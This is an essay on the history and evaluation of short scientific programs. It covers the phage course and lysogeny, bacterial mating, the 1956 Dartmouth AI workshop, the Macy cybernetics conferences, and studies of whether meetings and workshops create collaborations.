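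Lwoff differed from the Americans in his methods as well as his choice of virus. He said in his Nobel lecture that he worked on single bacteria because he liked neither mathematics nor statistics: "I like to see things, not calculate probabilities." Delbrück's course, which had a mathematics test, selected and trained people who liked counting large populations. Lwoff, who preferred to watch one cell, solved this problem first. The taste for statistics was not a bad one, since it had served Luria and Delbrück extremely well in 1943. But a program that admits and rewards only one taste in methods may leave some problems to be solved by people who would never have applied.

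### Phage lambda and gene regulation

Meanwhile, Esther Lederberg at the University of Wisconsin had found a dormant phage in *E. coli* itself, in the K-12 strain. She first described this phage, lambda, in 1950 in a typed bulletin that only about 100 people received, according to a bibliography entry for *Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli strain K-12*. Lederberg and Lederberg (1953), *Genetic Studies of Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli*, gave a fuller account.

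Esther Lederberg and her husband Joshua found the phage lambda by accident. Twice, a mixture of mutant K-12 stocks seemed to be contaminated, with plaques that were cloudy in the middle. Nearly all K-12 cultures carried lambda, but two mutant stocks had lost it and so had become vulnerable to it. Mixing them with K-12 that still carried lambda revealed the phage, because a researcher can see a dormant phage only when there is a second strain for it to infect.

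The couple then crossed lysogenic bacteria with sensitive ones and found that the offspring inherited lambda much as they would inherit a gene. They usually inherited it together with a gene for fermenting the sugar galactose. In one cross, 74 of 75 offspring had the same combination of the two traits as one of their parents. The Lederbergs could not yet tell whether lambda itself was on the chromosome or a nearby gene merely allowed the cell to carry it. Later work showed that lambda's DNA is part of the chromosome, at a fixed point, which was close to what the Wollmans had suspected.

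Work on lysogeny also led biologists to ask what keeps a complete set of virus genes switched off for generations, a question that work on the T phages could not raise. In his Nobel lecture, Lwoff gave the answer that had emerged by 1965. One of the prophage's genes makes a substance called a repressor, which attaches to a control site, the operator, and blocks the genes that the phage needs to multiply. Ultraviolet light sets off changes in the cell that inactivate the repressor, so those genes switch on and the cell bursts. The repressor also explains immunity, because it blocks the genes of any new phage of the same kind that enters the cell.

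Biologists found a similar arrangement in the lac operon, the genes that let *E. coli* digest the sugar lactose. According to *What has phage lambda ever done for us?*, researchers at the Pasteur Institute studied lambda and the lac operon in parallel in the 1950s and early 1960s, and learned the basic mechanisms of gene regulation from the two systems. Lwoff shared the 1965 Nobel Prize with his colleagues François Jacob and Jacques Monod. Biologists might have worked out the repressor from the lac operon alone, but finding the same mechanism in a virus and in a bacterium's own genes made it much easier to believe that it was general. Some prophages also change what their hosts can do. Lwoff's examples include the ability to make a toxin like that of diphtheria.

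### Bacterial mating and the wrong strain

Using *E. coli* strain B as the standard bacterium also kept the group from seeing that some bacteria mate. In the mid-1940s most biologists thought that bacteria never did. This made bacterial genes hard to study, because geneticists learn how genes are arranged by crossing two parents and seeing which traits the offspring inherit together. In June 1946 Joshua Lederberg, a 21-year-old medical student on leave at Yale, found that some bacteria do exchange genes.

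Lederberg (1996) describes the experiment in *Genetic Recombination in Escherichia coli*. He took two K-12 mutants, each unable to make two nutrients it needed, so neither could grow on a plain medium. A chance mutation can repair one defect, but two such repairs would almost never occur in the same cell, even among billions of cells. When he spread both mutants on the same plate, some colonies grew because they had combined working genes from both parents.

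Luria promptly tried to do the same with strain B, using resistance to phage as the trait he followed, and failed. Lederberg attributes the failure to the strain. K-12 was a lucky choice, made by his supervisor Edward Tatum, and only about one strain in twenty would have worked with the same procedure. At that rate, a laboratory that picked strains at random would have to try 14 of them to have a better-than-even chance of success, but a group that has agreed to use one strain can try only that one.

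Strain B hid the effect from Luria, and people at Caltech, where Delbrück worked from 1947, made much of his failure. For a time, a limitation of the standard strain therefore counted as evidence against a correct result. The doubts eased after Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard in Chicago repeated the experiment without trouble, using K-12 bacteria that Lederberg had sent them. Szilard had learned the group's methods on the phage course, but he still tested the claim on other bacteria.

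The group's commitment to strain B cannot explain why nobody had discovered mating earlier. Lederberg thought that biologists could have done his experiment soon after 1900. He and the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman blamed the delay mainly on the separation of disciplines. Most bacteriologists were medical people who wanted to kill bacteria, and few geneticists worked on bacteria. Even the old scientific name for bacteria, which means "fission fungi", implied that they could only divide. At the 1946 symposium, Lwoff, who later revived the study of lysogeny, argued with Lederberg at length and suggested that the two mutants were merely feeding each other. Lederberg came to see the argument as helpful, because a critical debate in front of so many geneticists won acceptance for his findings sooner than a published paper would have.

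### From standard material to blind spots

The two cases suggest a general argument about courses:

1. A course that wants its students to compare results has to give them standard material.
2. Any standard material hides some phenomena, and nobody can know in advance which ones.
3. Students go on using the material they trained on, and teach it to their own students.
4. The members of the field therefore overlook the same phenomena, and cannot find the gap by checking one another's work.

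Strain B and the T phages leave little doubt that standard material can hide important things, but it is less clear that students remain tied to it. Delbrück himself published a paper with the physicist Jean Weigle in 1951 on how an infecting phage interacts with a "carried phage", and the Lederbergs produced lambda using a method that Delbrück and Weigle had adapted from Lwoff's. A scientist interviewed for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, was therefore too sweeping in saying that Americans worked on the virulent phage T4 because they were "totally influenced by Delbrück", and that nobody worked on lambda until much later. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences memoir describes Delbrück as often wrong in his scientific judgement but always the first to admit it, so a group with a more stubborn leader might have taken longer to change course.

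People also moved between the two schools. The Wollmans' son Élie, who worked in Lwoff's laboratory, went to Caltech to study phage genetics with Delbrück, then returned to Paris and helped redefine the terms of lysogeny in 1953. Hayes reports that many members of the American group later spent time at the Pasteur Institute. Such exchanges are a good way for a group to find a subject it has left out, but they depend on another group having continued to study it.

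The argument is weakest here as an account of phage research. A whole field overlooks something only if everyone in it shares the same training, and the phage course never trained everyone. The course also didn't create the disbelief in lysogeny, which was common among microbiologists with no connection to Delbrück. A wider choice of bacteria would not have been enough to reveal lysogeny either. Laboratories had kept K-12 for more than 25 years before anyone noticed that it carried a phage, even though geneticists had studied it closely since 1944.

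Defenders of the course can also reply that its narrow choice made it succeed. Beginners with three weeks to learn a technique needed an experiment that ended the same way every time, but dormant phages become active unpredictably. Even Lwoff thought it natural to start with the phages that kill their hosts, and said that Delbrück's rigour had profoundly influenced modern virology. The American work also helped him interpret his own. In 1952 Hershey showed that a phage reproduces from its genetic material alone, which fitted later evidence that a prophage is the phage's DNA. If the course had divided its first six students among many viruses, they might still have missed lysogeny and learned much less about everything else.

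### How long the delay lasted

Delbrück negotiated the agreement on standard phages in 1944, and Lwoff answered the main questions in the autumn of 1949, so the agreement could have delayed those answers by at most about five years. Delbrück's own laboratory was publishing on lambda by 1951, so the agreement could have delayed its work by at most about seven.

The true delay was probably shorter. The Wollmans had the right idea in 1936, and by 1943 Eugène had planned the experiment that would test it. Persecution stopped them, and no phage course was involved. If the Americans had been more curious, someone might have started soon after the war and, allowing a year or two for equipment and practice, finished in 1946 or 1947, which would put the delay at two or three years. But it could also have been zero, because Lwoff was free to begin at any time after the war and waited until 1949 for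 reasons of his own. The estimate is a guess about what people would have done if attitudes had been different, and it could easily be off by a few years either way.

Any delay that strain B caused in research on bacterial mating was even shorter. Lederberg discovered mating two years after the agreement, and Luria's failure delayed acceptance of the discovery only among some scientists.

A delay of a few years is small compared with what the phage group achieved. But historians can only measure gaps that somebody eventually filled, and these two were filled quickly because people outside the group were already working on other material. Without such people, a gap can last much longer, as the 46 years between 1900 and Lederberg's experiment suggest. Lederberg wondered whether anyone would ever learn which discoveries the cautious, well-funded research of his own day was missing.

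## The case that programs only gather and name existing work

Admirers and critics of the phage course agree that it changed what its students did afterwards, but a sceptic would say that most short programs change very little. On this view, organisers invite people who already work on a subject, they talk and then carry on as before, and later writers credit the meeting with whatever the participants achieve. The 1956 Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence fits this view best. Its organiser, John McCarthy, wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that "there was no real joint work", though many people call the project the birth of a field.

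### The plan and the money

McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College. He knew several scientists interested in intelligent machines, and he had heard that the RAND Corporation had run a successful summer study on a defence topic. He thought a few people working full time for a summer might also make significant progress on machine intelligence.

Three others signed the proposal: Marvin Minsky, a young mathematician at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon, who had attended the Moore School Lectures nine years earlier. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men. They would start from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate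 it. Their topics included language, networks of artificial nerve cells, the difficulty of calculations and the role of randomness in creativity. McCarthy hoped that by summer he would have a model of a thinking machine almost ready to program, according to Hertog (2026) in Dartmouth's alumni magazine.

McCarthy remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the request was for $13,500 for two months, and the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, who handled the application, called this "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". Drawing on the archives, Penn (2023) reports in *Animo nullius* that Morison also doubted that a seminar was the right way to make discoveries in a subject he considered "pre-Newtonian".

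The effect of the smaller grant is unclear because McCarthy's accounts of the money conflict. In 1987 he doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500 and blamed the timing instead, since the money came in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. In a 2011 interview he said that the foundation had not given them nearly enough. He mentioned other commitments in that interview too, so he may have been right about the timing.

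### Eight weeks in Hanover

In May 1956 McCarthy told Morison to expect eleven people, six for the whole eight weeks, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. Attendance would have averaged eight people. The best record of what happened instead comes from participants' notes, which Grace Solomonoff, the wife of participant Ray Solomonoff, pieced together in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*.

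The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came, but many stayed for a day or less, and between three and about eight people attended the daily sessions. Grace Solomonoff writes that only her husband, McCarthy and Minsky stayed for the full eight weeks. She may be overstating Minsky's attendance. Trenchard More, whom Rochester sent in his place for three weeks, kept an attendance record that lists only four people for the whole fifth week, and Minsky is not among them.

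On most weekdays the group met in a mathematics classroom, where someone led a discussion of his own work. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electrical machine that rearranged its connections until it became stable. Arthur Samuel of IBM discussed his checkers program. On 7 August, with less than two weeks left, McCarthy asked whether everyone would like to work on chess. Rochester and Oliver Selfridge were willing. Samuel thought checkers would do just as well, while Minsky firmly opposed chess and wanted people to take up his approach to geometry. They never agreed on a project. *The birth of "A.I."* (2026), by archivists at Dartmouth's Rauner Library, describes the summer as "a rolling series of talks and meetings" with a changing cast.

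Much of the work they discussed was already well advanced. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, traces several examples:

- In about 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program for Cambridge's EDSAC computer that learned where to shop. It tried simulated shops at random until it found the article it wanted, and remembered what else it had seen on the way. The next time it needed one of those articles, it went straight to the right shop.
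- In 1954 Samuel completed a version of his checkers program that learned from play, and two other researchers, Farley and Clark, published a computer simulation of a network of nerve cells.
- In December 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon finished testing by hand their Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems.

In March 1955, engineers held a symposium on machines that simulate the brain. Rochester sat on the panel and Minsky joined the discussion, so two of the four proposers had publicly debated many of the main issues five months before they wrote to the foundation.

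### What McCarthy thought the workshop achieved

McCarthy's own account supports the sceptic on most points. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he recalled that people already working on AI mainly kept their previous approaches, and that those who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI. Only Samuel and the team behind the Logic Theorist had results from computer programs, while McCarthy wrote that he and Minsky "had theories".

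He could remember two direct results. Minsky suggested that a program might prove theorems in geometry by using a diagram to decide which steps to try. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter, who had not been at Dartmouth, built such a program by 1959. McCarthy himself picked up list processing from Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw. List processing stores data as chains of linked items, which a program can lengthen or rearrange as it runs. It led him to Lisp, a programming language he began in 1958 and that AI researchers used for decades.

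Grace Solomonoff adds a third example. Her husband, Ray, asked McCarthy how a machine could predict the next symbol in a long sequence. The next day McCarthy told him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that was printing exactly that sequence, and suggested that he would bet on its next symbol being correct. Ray Solomonoff later built a theory of prediction on this idea. Its predictions are based on the programs that could have produced the data so far, with the most weight on the shortest ones. McCarthy therefore helped to start a line of work that he would not have chosen himself, because he had little faith in methods based on probability.

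These exchanges are evidence that the workshop did more than gather people. List processing is the weakest example, because McCarthy could have learned about it when Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist at a meeting of engineers that September. The conversation about the old house is less likely to have happened elsewhere, because it came from two people with different views being in the same place for two days running.

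McCarthy thought the name mattered more than any of these results. He and Shannon had recently edited a collection of papers, titled *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted something modest. Many of the papers disappointed McCarthy, so for the summer project he chose "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast". According to Grace Solomonoff, he also wanted to avoid "cybernetics", because using it would have meant either accepting its founder, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, as a guru or arguing with him.

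As evidence that the name mattered, he cited a meeting in the spring of 1958. He and Minsky, by then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's electronics research laboratory, that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. Wiesner welcomed the idea instead of giving them "a blank stare". But Wiesner was unusually well prepared to hear it. In 1952 he had been a guest at one of the cybernetics conferences, in the session where Ashby presented the homeostat and a paper on chess-playing machines. Wiesner might have welcomed a laboratory for "thinking machines" just as warmly.

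McCarthy also observed that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. Newell and Simon are an exception, since they had the most impressive program at Dartmouth and kept calling their work "complex information processing" for years. The observation may also be circular, because people who resist a field's name can easily be left off its list of contributors, however good their work is. In *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh cites Stephanie Dick's finding that later theorem-proving programs were far more capable than the Logic Theorist, but used techniques that did not imitate human thought, and their makers did not call them AI.

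### Did Dartmouth turn AI towards symbols?

Even if the workshop did little else, it might have determined what kind of AI people pursued. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, writes that it set the stage for decades of research by distinguishing the new field from related efforts and defining its main areas. For most of those decades the leading approach was symbolic AI, in which a program stores facts as statements and applies explicit rules to them. The Logic Theorist, for instance, searched for a proof in a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to abandon unpromising branches.

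A neural network, by contrast, consists of simulated nerve cells and learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. In the 1950s, research on neural networks belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to the Open University's *Conclusion*, cybernetics dealt with feedback and with bodies acting in their environments, while symbolic AI dealt with digital computation, rules and abstract thought.

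Nobody at Dartmouth seems to have tried to exclude neural networks. The proposal lists "neuron nets" third among its seven topics and says the problem needs more theoretical work. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them, and Rochester had simulated them on computers. Ashby and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, two leading figures in cybernetics, came. The papers participants published at the engineers' meeting that September included one on the Logic Theorist and one on Rochester's simulation of how nerve cells might form groups.

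The best evidence that the workshop helped symbolic AI is Minsky's change of mind. He later wrote that an early scheme for learning with symbols, which Ray Solomonoff showed him, "completely replaced my older approach". Solomonoff wrote 175 pages of notes on the scheme during the workshop, and the two men discussed it often. But they were already close friends, so Minsky would probably have seen it anyway. At the March 1955 symposium, he was also already sceptical of network models that spread each memory over many connections. Dartmouth may have brought his change of direction forward by some months.

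One convert could make a large difference only through what he did next, so the later institutions matter more here than the summer. Minsky and McCarthy founded their MIT group in 1958. By 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where he started another, while Newell and Simon built a third at what became Carnegie Mellon University. These were the leading American centres for AI research and graduate teaching, and in Haigh's account their leaders drew firm boundaries during the 1960s that excluded many cybernetics topics. Newell recalled that people who worked on neural networks ended up in electrical engineering departments, and AI people in computer science.

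Books and prizes reinforced the division. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, co-edited *Computers and Thought*, a collection of papers with a long bibliography by Minsky. There were no textbooks yet, so the editors' choices probably shaped many courses taught by people new to the subject. In 1969 Minsky co-wrote a book on the limits of a simple neural network that had been popular with early researchers. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who all favoured symbols by then, were four of the eleven men who won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, in its first decade.

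The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a turning point at Dartmouth in 1956. Haigh cites an analysis that found neural network research was cited more prominently than symbolic research through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and much less prominently in the 1970s and 1980s. Citations lag research by a few years, but a shift in 1956 should have shown up well before the mid-1960s.

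The historian Ronald Kline, who studied the workshop's unpublished records, came to a similar conclusion. As Penn summarises his findings, Dartmouth was not the launch pad that people have described, because the foundation halved the funding, participants dropped out or left after a day, and their interests sprawled. Penn instead points to support from IBM, the Rockefeller Foundation and Bell Laboratories, and argues that AI did well because it suited what companies wanted. IBM's part is less certain, because McCarthy recalled that the company only tolerated AI in the 1950s and turned against it in 1959. Universities may have mattered more, since the MIT group reportedly had an annual budget in the millions of dollars less than ten years after Dartmouth.

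### The Macy conferences

The cybernetics meetings make a useful comparison because the field fared so differently. The Macy Foundation held ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, nearly all in a New York hotel. McCulloch chaired them, and the core group included Wiener, John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, along with psychologists, physiologists and psychiatrists. The conferences with recorded dates lasted two or three days each. If the others were similar, the whole series took about three weeks, as long as a single phage course, but spread over seven years.

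The group was slow to settle on a subject. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, which draws mainly on books by Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the conference had three different titles in its first four meetings. After the sixth, the newly appointed editor of the proceedings found the existing title too long, so members adopted "cybernetics", the title of Wiener's recent book. By the eighth meeting, two years later, both Wiener and von Neumann had dropped out.

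Members kept returning to the same arguments. At the first meeting, the physiologist Ralph Gerard said that the brain works more like an analog device, with continuously varying signals, than a digital one. He said much the same at the seventh, and members still could not agree on what the distinction meant. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie kept giving talks on psychoanalysis, and the mathematically minded members kept attacking them. When McCulloch was asked at the end to write up what the group agreed on, he offered that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

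Von Neumann wanted a geneticist in the Macy group and arranged for Max Delbrück to attend its fifth conference, in 1948, hoping he would join. Delbrück never went back, and in the 1960s he told Heims that the conference had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". His memory of it may have grown harsher over the years, and the first day was devoted to language, which was far from his field. Still, his own students left Cold Spring Harbor able to do an experiment, and he may have been impatient with the Macy group because it had no common technique to teach and no standard material on which to settle its disputes.

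Historians have mostly attributed the fate of cybernetics to its lack of institutions. Penn quotes Andrew Pickering's argument that the field developed outside universities and so lacked "access to the means of reproduction". The Macy conferences could not formally train students, grant degrees or set a stable research agenda. Dupuy, whom Penn also cites, calls cybernetics a failure compared with information theory, which became established in the engineers' professional institute.

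Pickering's explanation is convincing, but it does not show that the Macy conferences were worse than Dartmouth, which could not train students or grant degrees either. The difference came afterwards, when AI researchers founded university laboratories with graduate students. Cybernetics had money at the start, since the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the research that led to Wiener's book. It also had an excellent name, and by 1950 the popular press was so excited about cybernetics that Gerard complained about inflated claims. A catchy name and a gathering of brilliant people were therefore not enough to create a lasting discipline, which counts against the view that the name Dartmouth gave AI established it as a field.

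"Failure" may also be too strong a word, because a history that follows only the name "cybernetics" would miss what happened to the ideas. Few universities today have a department of cybernetics, but the Open University points out that its ideas have returned under other names. Neural networks also eventually came back, as part of AI.

### How commemoration changes the story

People who write for an anniversary start with a success and look back for the day it began. In October 2026 Dartmouth held a conference for the workshop's seventieth anniversary. The event page, Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, states that the 1956 project "launched the field". The college's library notes that the college did not formally sponsor or organise the workshop, which is why its archive has so few documents on it. Hertog, writing before the anniversary, says research money dried up when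 the workshop failed to deliver. But McCarthy and Minsky got their laboratory less than two years after the workshop, and Haigh dates funders' reluctance to the early 1970s.

The phage group's reputation also owes something to *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a 1966 book of essays by Delbrück's friends and colleagues to mark his sixtieth birthday. De Chadarevian writes in *Designs for Life* that it began a series of books and articles about where molecular biology came from. She also reports the biochemist Joseph Fruton's suggestion that the fame of a rival group, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, had encouraged its publication. Four scientists had won Nobel Prizes in 1962 for work there on the structures of DNA and proteins.

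One of the four, John Kendrew, reviewed the Festschrift in *Scientific American* in 1967. He argued that molecular biology had two schools: the phage workers, who asked how genes carry information, and his own, which used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules. The biochemist Seymour Cohen, who had worked on phage, objected that the phage group's story left out biochemistry's contributions. In the 1980s the historian Pnina Abir-Am went further and treated such recollections as part of the effort to make a new discipline legitimate. The critics also had their own points of view. Kendrew and Cohen were defending their own traditions, and Fruton never accepted that molecular biology was anything more than biochemistry.

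De Chadarevian shows how late the name "molecular biology" became established in Britain, and tries not to propose yet another origin. The Cambridge laboratory began in 1947 as a two-man unit, and much of the work now called molecular biology, including James Watson and Francis Crick's on DNA, then counted as biophysics. The unit took the new name only in 1957, when it was short of space and needed new allies to get its own building. At about the same time Kendrew, editor of the planned *Journal of Molecular Biophysics*, changed its title to the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. De Chadarevian thinks such names matter because they help people win money and support. The field's name came after the discoveries in Cambridge and before most of them at Dartmouth, but people in both places used it to ask for a laboratory.

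A story about a summer course can also leave out who funded the research. Creager (2010), in *The paradox of the phage group*, points out that charities fighting polio and cancer paid for a great deal of virus research before the US government did so on a large scale. Emory Ellis's phage project, which Delbrück joined in 1938, was meant to improve understanding of viruses in cancer. After Delbrück returned to Caltech, the polio charity that ran the March of Dimes supported his phage research. Without charity funding, many of the course's former students might have had nowhere to use what they had learned.

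All this weakens the broad claim that the phage course founded molecular biology. The saying that almost every lineage in the American field leads back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey is less impressive because the result depends on where the tracing starts. Tracing back from work on protein structures would lead to Cambridge, where many young Americans went after their doctorates and learned methods that they took home. The evidence that the course trained phage researchers is more reliable, because much of it comes from annual reports written in the 1940s, before their writers knew there would be anything to commemorate.

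### Programs that nobody remembers

Anniversaries also create survivorship bias, the error of judging a practice only by the cases that lasted long enough to be seen, because nobody celebrates a summer program that led nowhere. Suppose 100 young subjects each hold a summer program, 100 similar subjects do not, and five in each group grow into fields. The programs would have made no difference. But a historian who started from the ten successful fields would find that half of them had a founding summer, which participants remembered fondly and in detail, and would find little record of the other 95 programs.

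Now suppose that ten of the 100 subjects with programs had succeeded instead of five. The programs might then have doubled a subject's chances, but the famous stories would look much the same. We cannot distinguish the two cases by collecting more such stories, however well researched.

Some early AI gatherings are now half-forgotten. McCarthy and Minsky spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, working on their different approaches to machine intelligence. Three of Dartmouth's four proposers were therefore together four years before Dartmouth, but few people would call that summer the birth of a field. Cordeschi considers the transcripts of the March 1955 symposium a unique inventory of the problems that occupied AI for the next decade, yet the event remains little known. As far as anyone can tell, the discussions at Dartmouth were no better, but Dartmouth had the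 name "artificial intelligence" and participants who later became famous.

Including the Macy conferences only partly corrects this bias. They are well known because Wiener, von Neumann and Mead took part and because Heims spent years reconstructing them, so they are hardly typical of programs that left no discipline behind. A fairer sample would come from lists drawn up before the results were known, such as a foundation's grant files. Morison did not know in 1955 whether his $7,500 grant would produce anything, and the same files should contain other small grants with uncertain results that he and his colleagues made that year.

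## Do short programs create lasting collaborations?

Old grant files could show how many short programs came to nothing, but not what participants in the rest would have done if they hadn't attended. If the same people would have met and worked together anyway, the programs deserve little credit for the fields that followed. For a course held in 1945, historians can only guess whether they would have. Economists have studied this question for more recent meetings, usually by finding cases where chance decided who met whom.

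### How selection can look like success

Suppose some researchers are looking for new collaborators and others are content with the ones they have. Over two years, 30 per cent of the seekers and 5 per cent of the others start working with someone new. A summer program admits 100 people, and 80 of them are seekers, because seekers are more eager to apply. Among 100 colleagues who don't attend, only 20 are seekers.

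Even if the program has no effect, 25 of its participants will start a new collaboration (24 seekers and one other), compared with 10 of the colleagues (six seekers and four others). An organiser comparing the two groups would conclude that the program had increased collaborations 2.5-fold.

Choosing participants from the applicants at random would solve the problem. If 200 similar people applied for the 100 places, the 100 admitted and the 100 turned away would each include about 80 people looking for collaborators, so any large difference that appeared later would probably come from the program. Comparing participants with colleagues of the same age, subject and publication record would not solve the problem, because a CV does not show whether someone is looking for collaborators.

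### Ninety minutes at Harvard

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment built around a Harvard Medical School offer of up to $800,000 for research on medical imaging. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening meetings in early 2012, and about 400 researchers came. The organisers randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people, four rooms each night. For 90 minutes, participants took turns standing beside a poster of their own idea and walking round to discuss other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about one another as people who shared a room, and missed only the conversation.

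Of the possible pairs of people who attended on the same night but in different rooms, 33 (0.16 per cent) applied for a grant together. At that rate, about 11 same-room pairs would have applied, but 19 did. Ninety minutes in the same room therefore seems to have produced about eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at 75 per cent, but the estimate is very imprecise because so few pairs applied. Their range is 4 to 112 per cent, and in some versions of their analysis the effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

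Boudreau and colleagues showed that a brief meeting can start a collaboration, but not that the collaboration lasts. The application deadline was only about five weeks after the meetings, and they did not check whether the new pairs went on to publish anything. Random assignment rules out the selection effect here, but only for people who had already decided to come and who needed a partner to apply. Two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had been at the meetings, so most applicants found their partners elsewhere. Reviewers scored the same-room applications no higher than the rest.

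Nearly all of the effect of sharing a room came from pairs in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists, with no measurable effect on pairs in different areas. The grants were meant to bring imaging specialists together with clinicians, but there was no sign that sharing a room helped those mixed pairs in particular.

### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so researchers could see who had planned to attend. The cancellation affected all of them, whether or not they were looking for collaborators.

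In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin counted the papers that people in the 2012 programme later wrote with one another, and did the same for the three previous meetings. To allow for general changes from year to year, they also followed the participants in a similar political science conference that went ahead each April. In all, they tracked 17,467 academics.

The cancellation lowered a person's chance of later writing with another participant by about 16 per cent. In total, 76 fewer pairs collaborated. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports the same loss as 548 joint papers instead of the 624 the researchers expected. The clearest losses were among people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet.

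However, Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the total number of papers people published or the number of new co-authors they gained. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss, but they suggest that many people found someone else to work with. On this evidence, a conference affects who people work with more than how much work they do.

The change may still matter, because some partners are better than others. When people from the cancelled meeting published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on a list of 149. Campos and colleagues think that conferences help people find good partners outside their usual circle. They tested this by measuring how often a person's co-authors had also written with one another. Among the association's four meetings, this clustering fell least after the cancelled one. But the falls had already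 been getting smaller each year before the hurricane, and the effect was not statistically significant in the full sample, which weakens the evidence for this idea.

### A week at a Gordon conference

The Gordon Research Conferences are much more like a residential program. At each one, between 80 and 150 scientists selected by application spend a week living together at a remote site, usually in college dormitories, with afternoons free for informal activities. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) compared 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995 with non-attendees who had similar research topics, experience and publication records.

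Matching of this kind does not account for people who attend because they are already looking for collaborators. Among people who had never published with another attendee, attending the conference appeared to increase collaborations with other attendees more than tenfold. Chai and Freeman then tried to remove the selection effect. They predicted each person's attendance from how far away they lived, how long they had been publishing and how closely their record resembled the average attendee's, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. The estimated increase fell to 9.4 per cent.

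The drop suggests that most of the apparent effect was selection, but the smaller figure is not reliable either. The method works only if distance, experience and similarity affect collaboration only through attendance, which is doubtful. Young researchers may look for collaborators whether or not they attend, and people with similar interests have more reason to work together anyway. Chai and Freeman accept that they may not have removed the selection effect completely. A better test would have compared attendees with people who won a place but did not attend. They had hoped to do this, but the organisers had privacy concerns.

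The total number of collaborations rose by 2.1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. As in the hurricane study, attendees worked with different people but hardly more often.

Meeting in person may also help scientists learn about each other's work. Chai and Freeman also interviewed 18 life scientists, including a French epigeneticist who recalled hearing about microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, at a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone had published on them. In *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, Tham (2018) found that scientists cited one another's work more after serving together on panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health. The effect lasted for up to ten years and was larger for pairs who had met more often. People join these panels to judge proposals rather than to find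 partners, so selection is less of a concern than it is with conferences.

### A lottery for women economists

The best evidence on careers comes from a two-day workshop for women in junior faculty posts, which the American Economic Association set up because few women held senior ones. Groups of four or five women with similar research interests met one or two senior economists, and each participant received about an hour of comments on her own work. Panels covered subjects such as publishing, grants and tenure. There were too many applicants, so the organisers chose participants by lottery within each research area.

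*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women who applied to the workshop between 2004 and 2014. By 2018, the workshop had raised the share in tenured or tenure-track posts by 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 74 per cent for the whole sample. It had raised the share with tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by 9.3 points, compared with an average of 12.6 per cent. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the true gain at the top 50 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The workshop also increased the number of papers the women published before tenure by about 1.6.

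The workshop raised the share of women with tenure at leading departments, but the share at unranked ones fell, so the overall share did not rise. Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 28 got in on a later attempt, so Ginther and colleagues based their analysis on the original draw.

The two-day program had a surprisingly large effect on careers. Better publication and grant records seem to explain only about a third of the effect on tenure at the top 50. Ginther and colleagues suggest that role models, contacts and advice on how the profession works may account for some of the rest. They know of many participants who kept in touch for years, but they did not measure whether these women wrote papers together. The trial is therefore good evidence that a short program can change careers, but it provides little evidence about collaboration.

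### From short meetings to residential programs

None of these meetings lasted more than a week. The Harvard evenings and the political science conference, which ran for four days and had close to 3,000 papers, resemble a residential program only in bringing people face to face. The economists' workshop selected its participants and gave them small groups and mentors, as a modern fellowship does, but it was shorter. Participants in the Gordon conferences lived together, but most were established in their subjects and did not carry out a project there.

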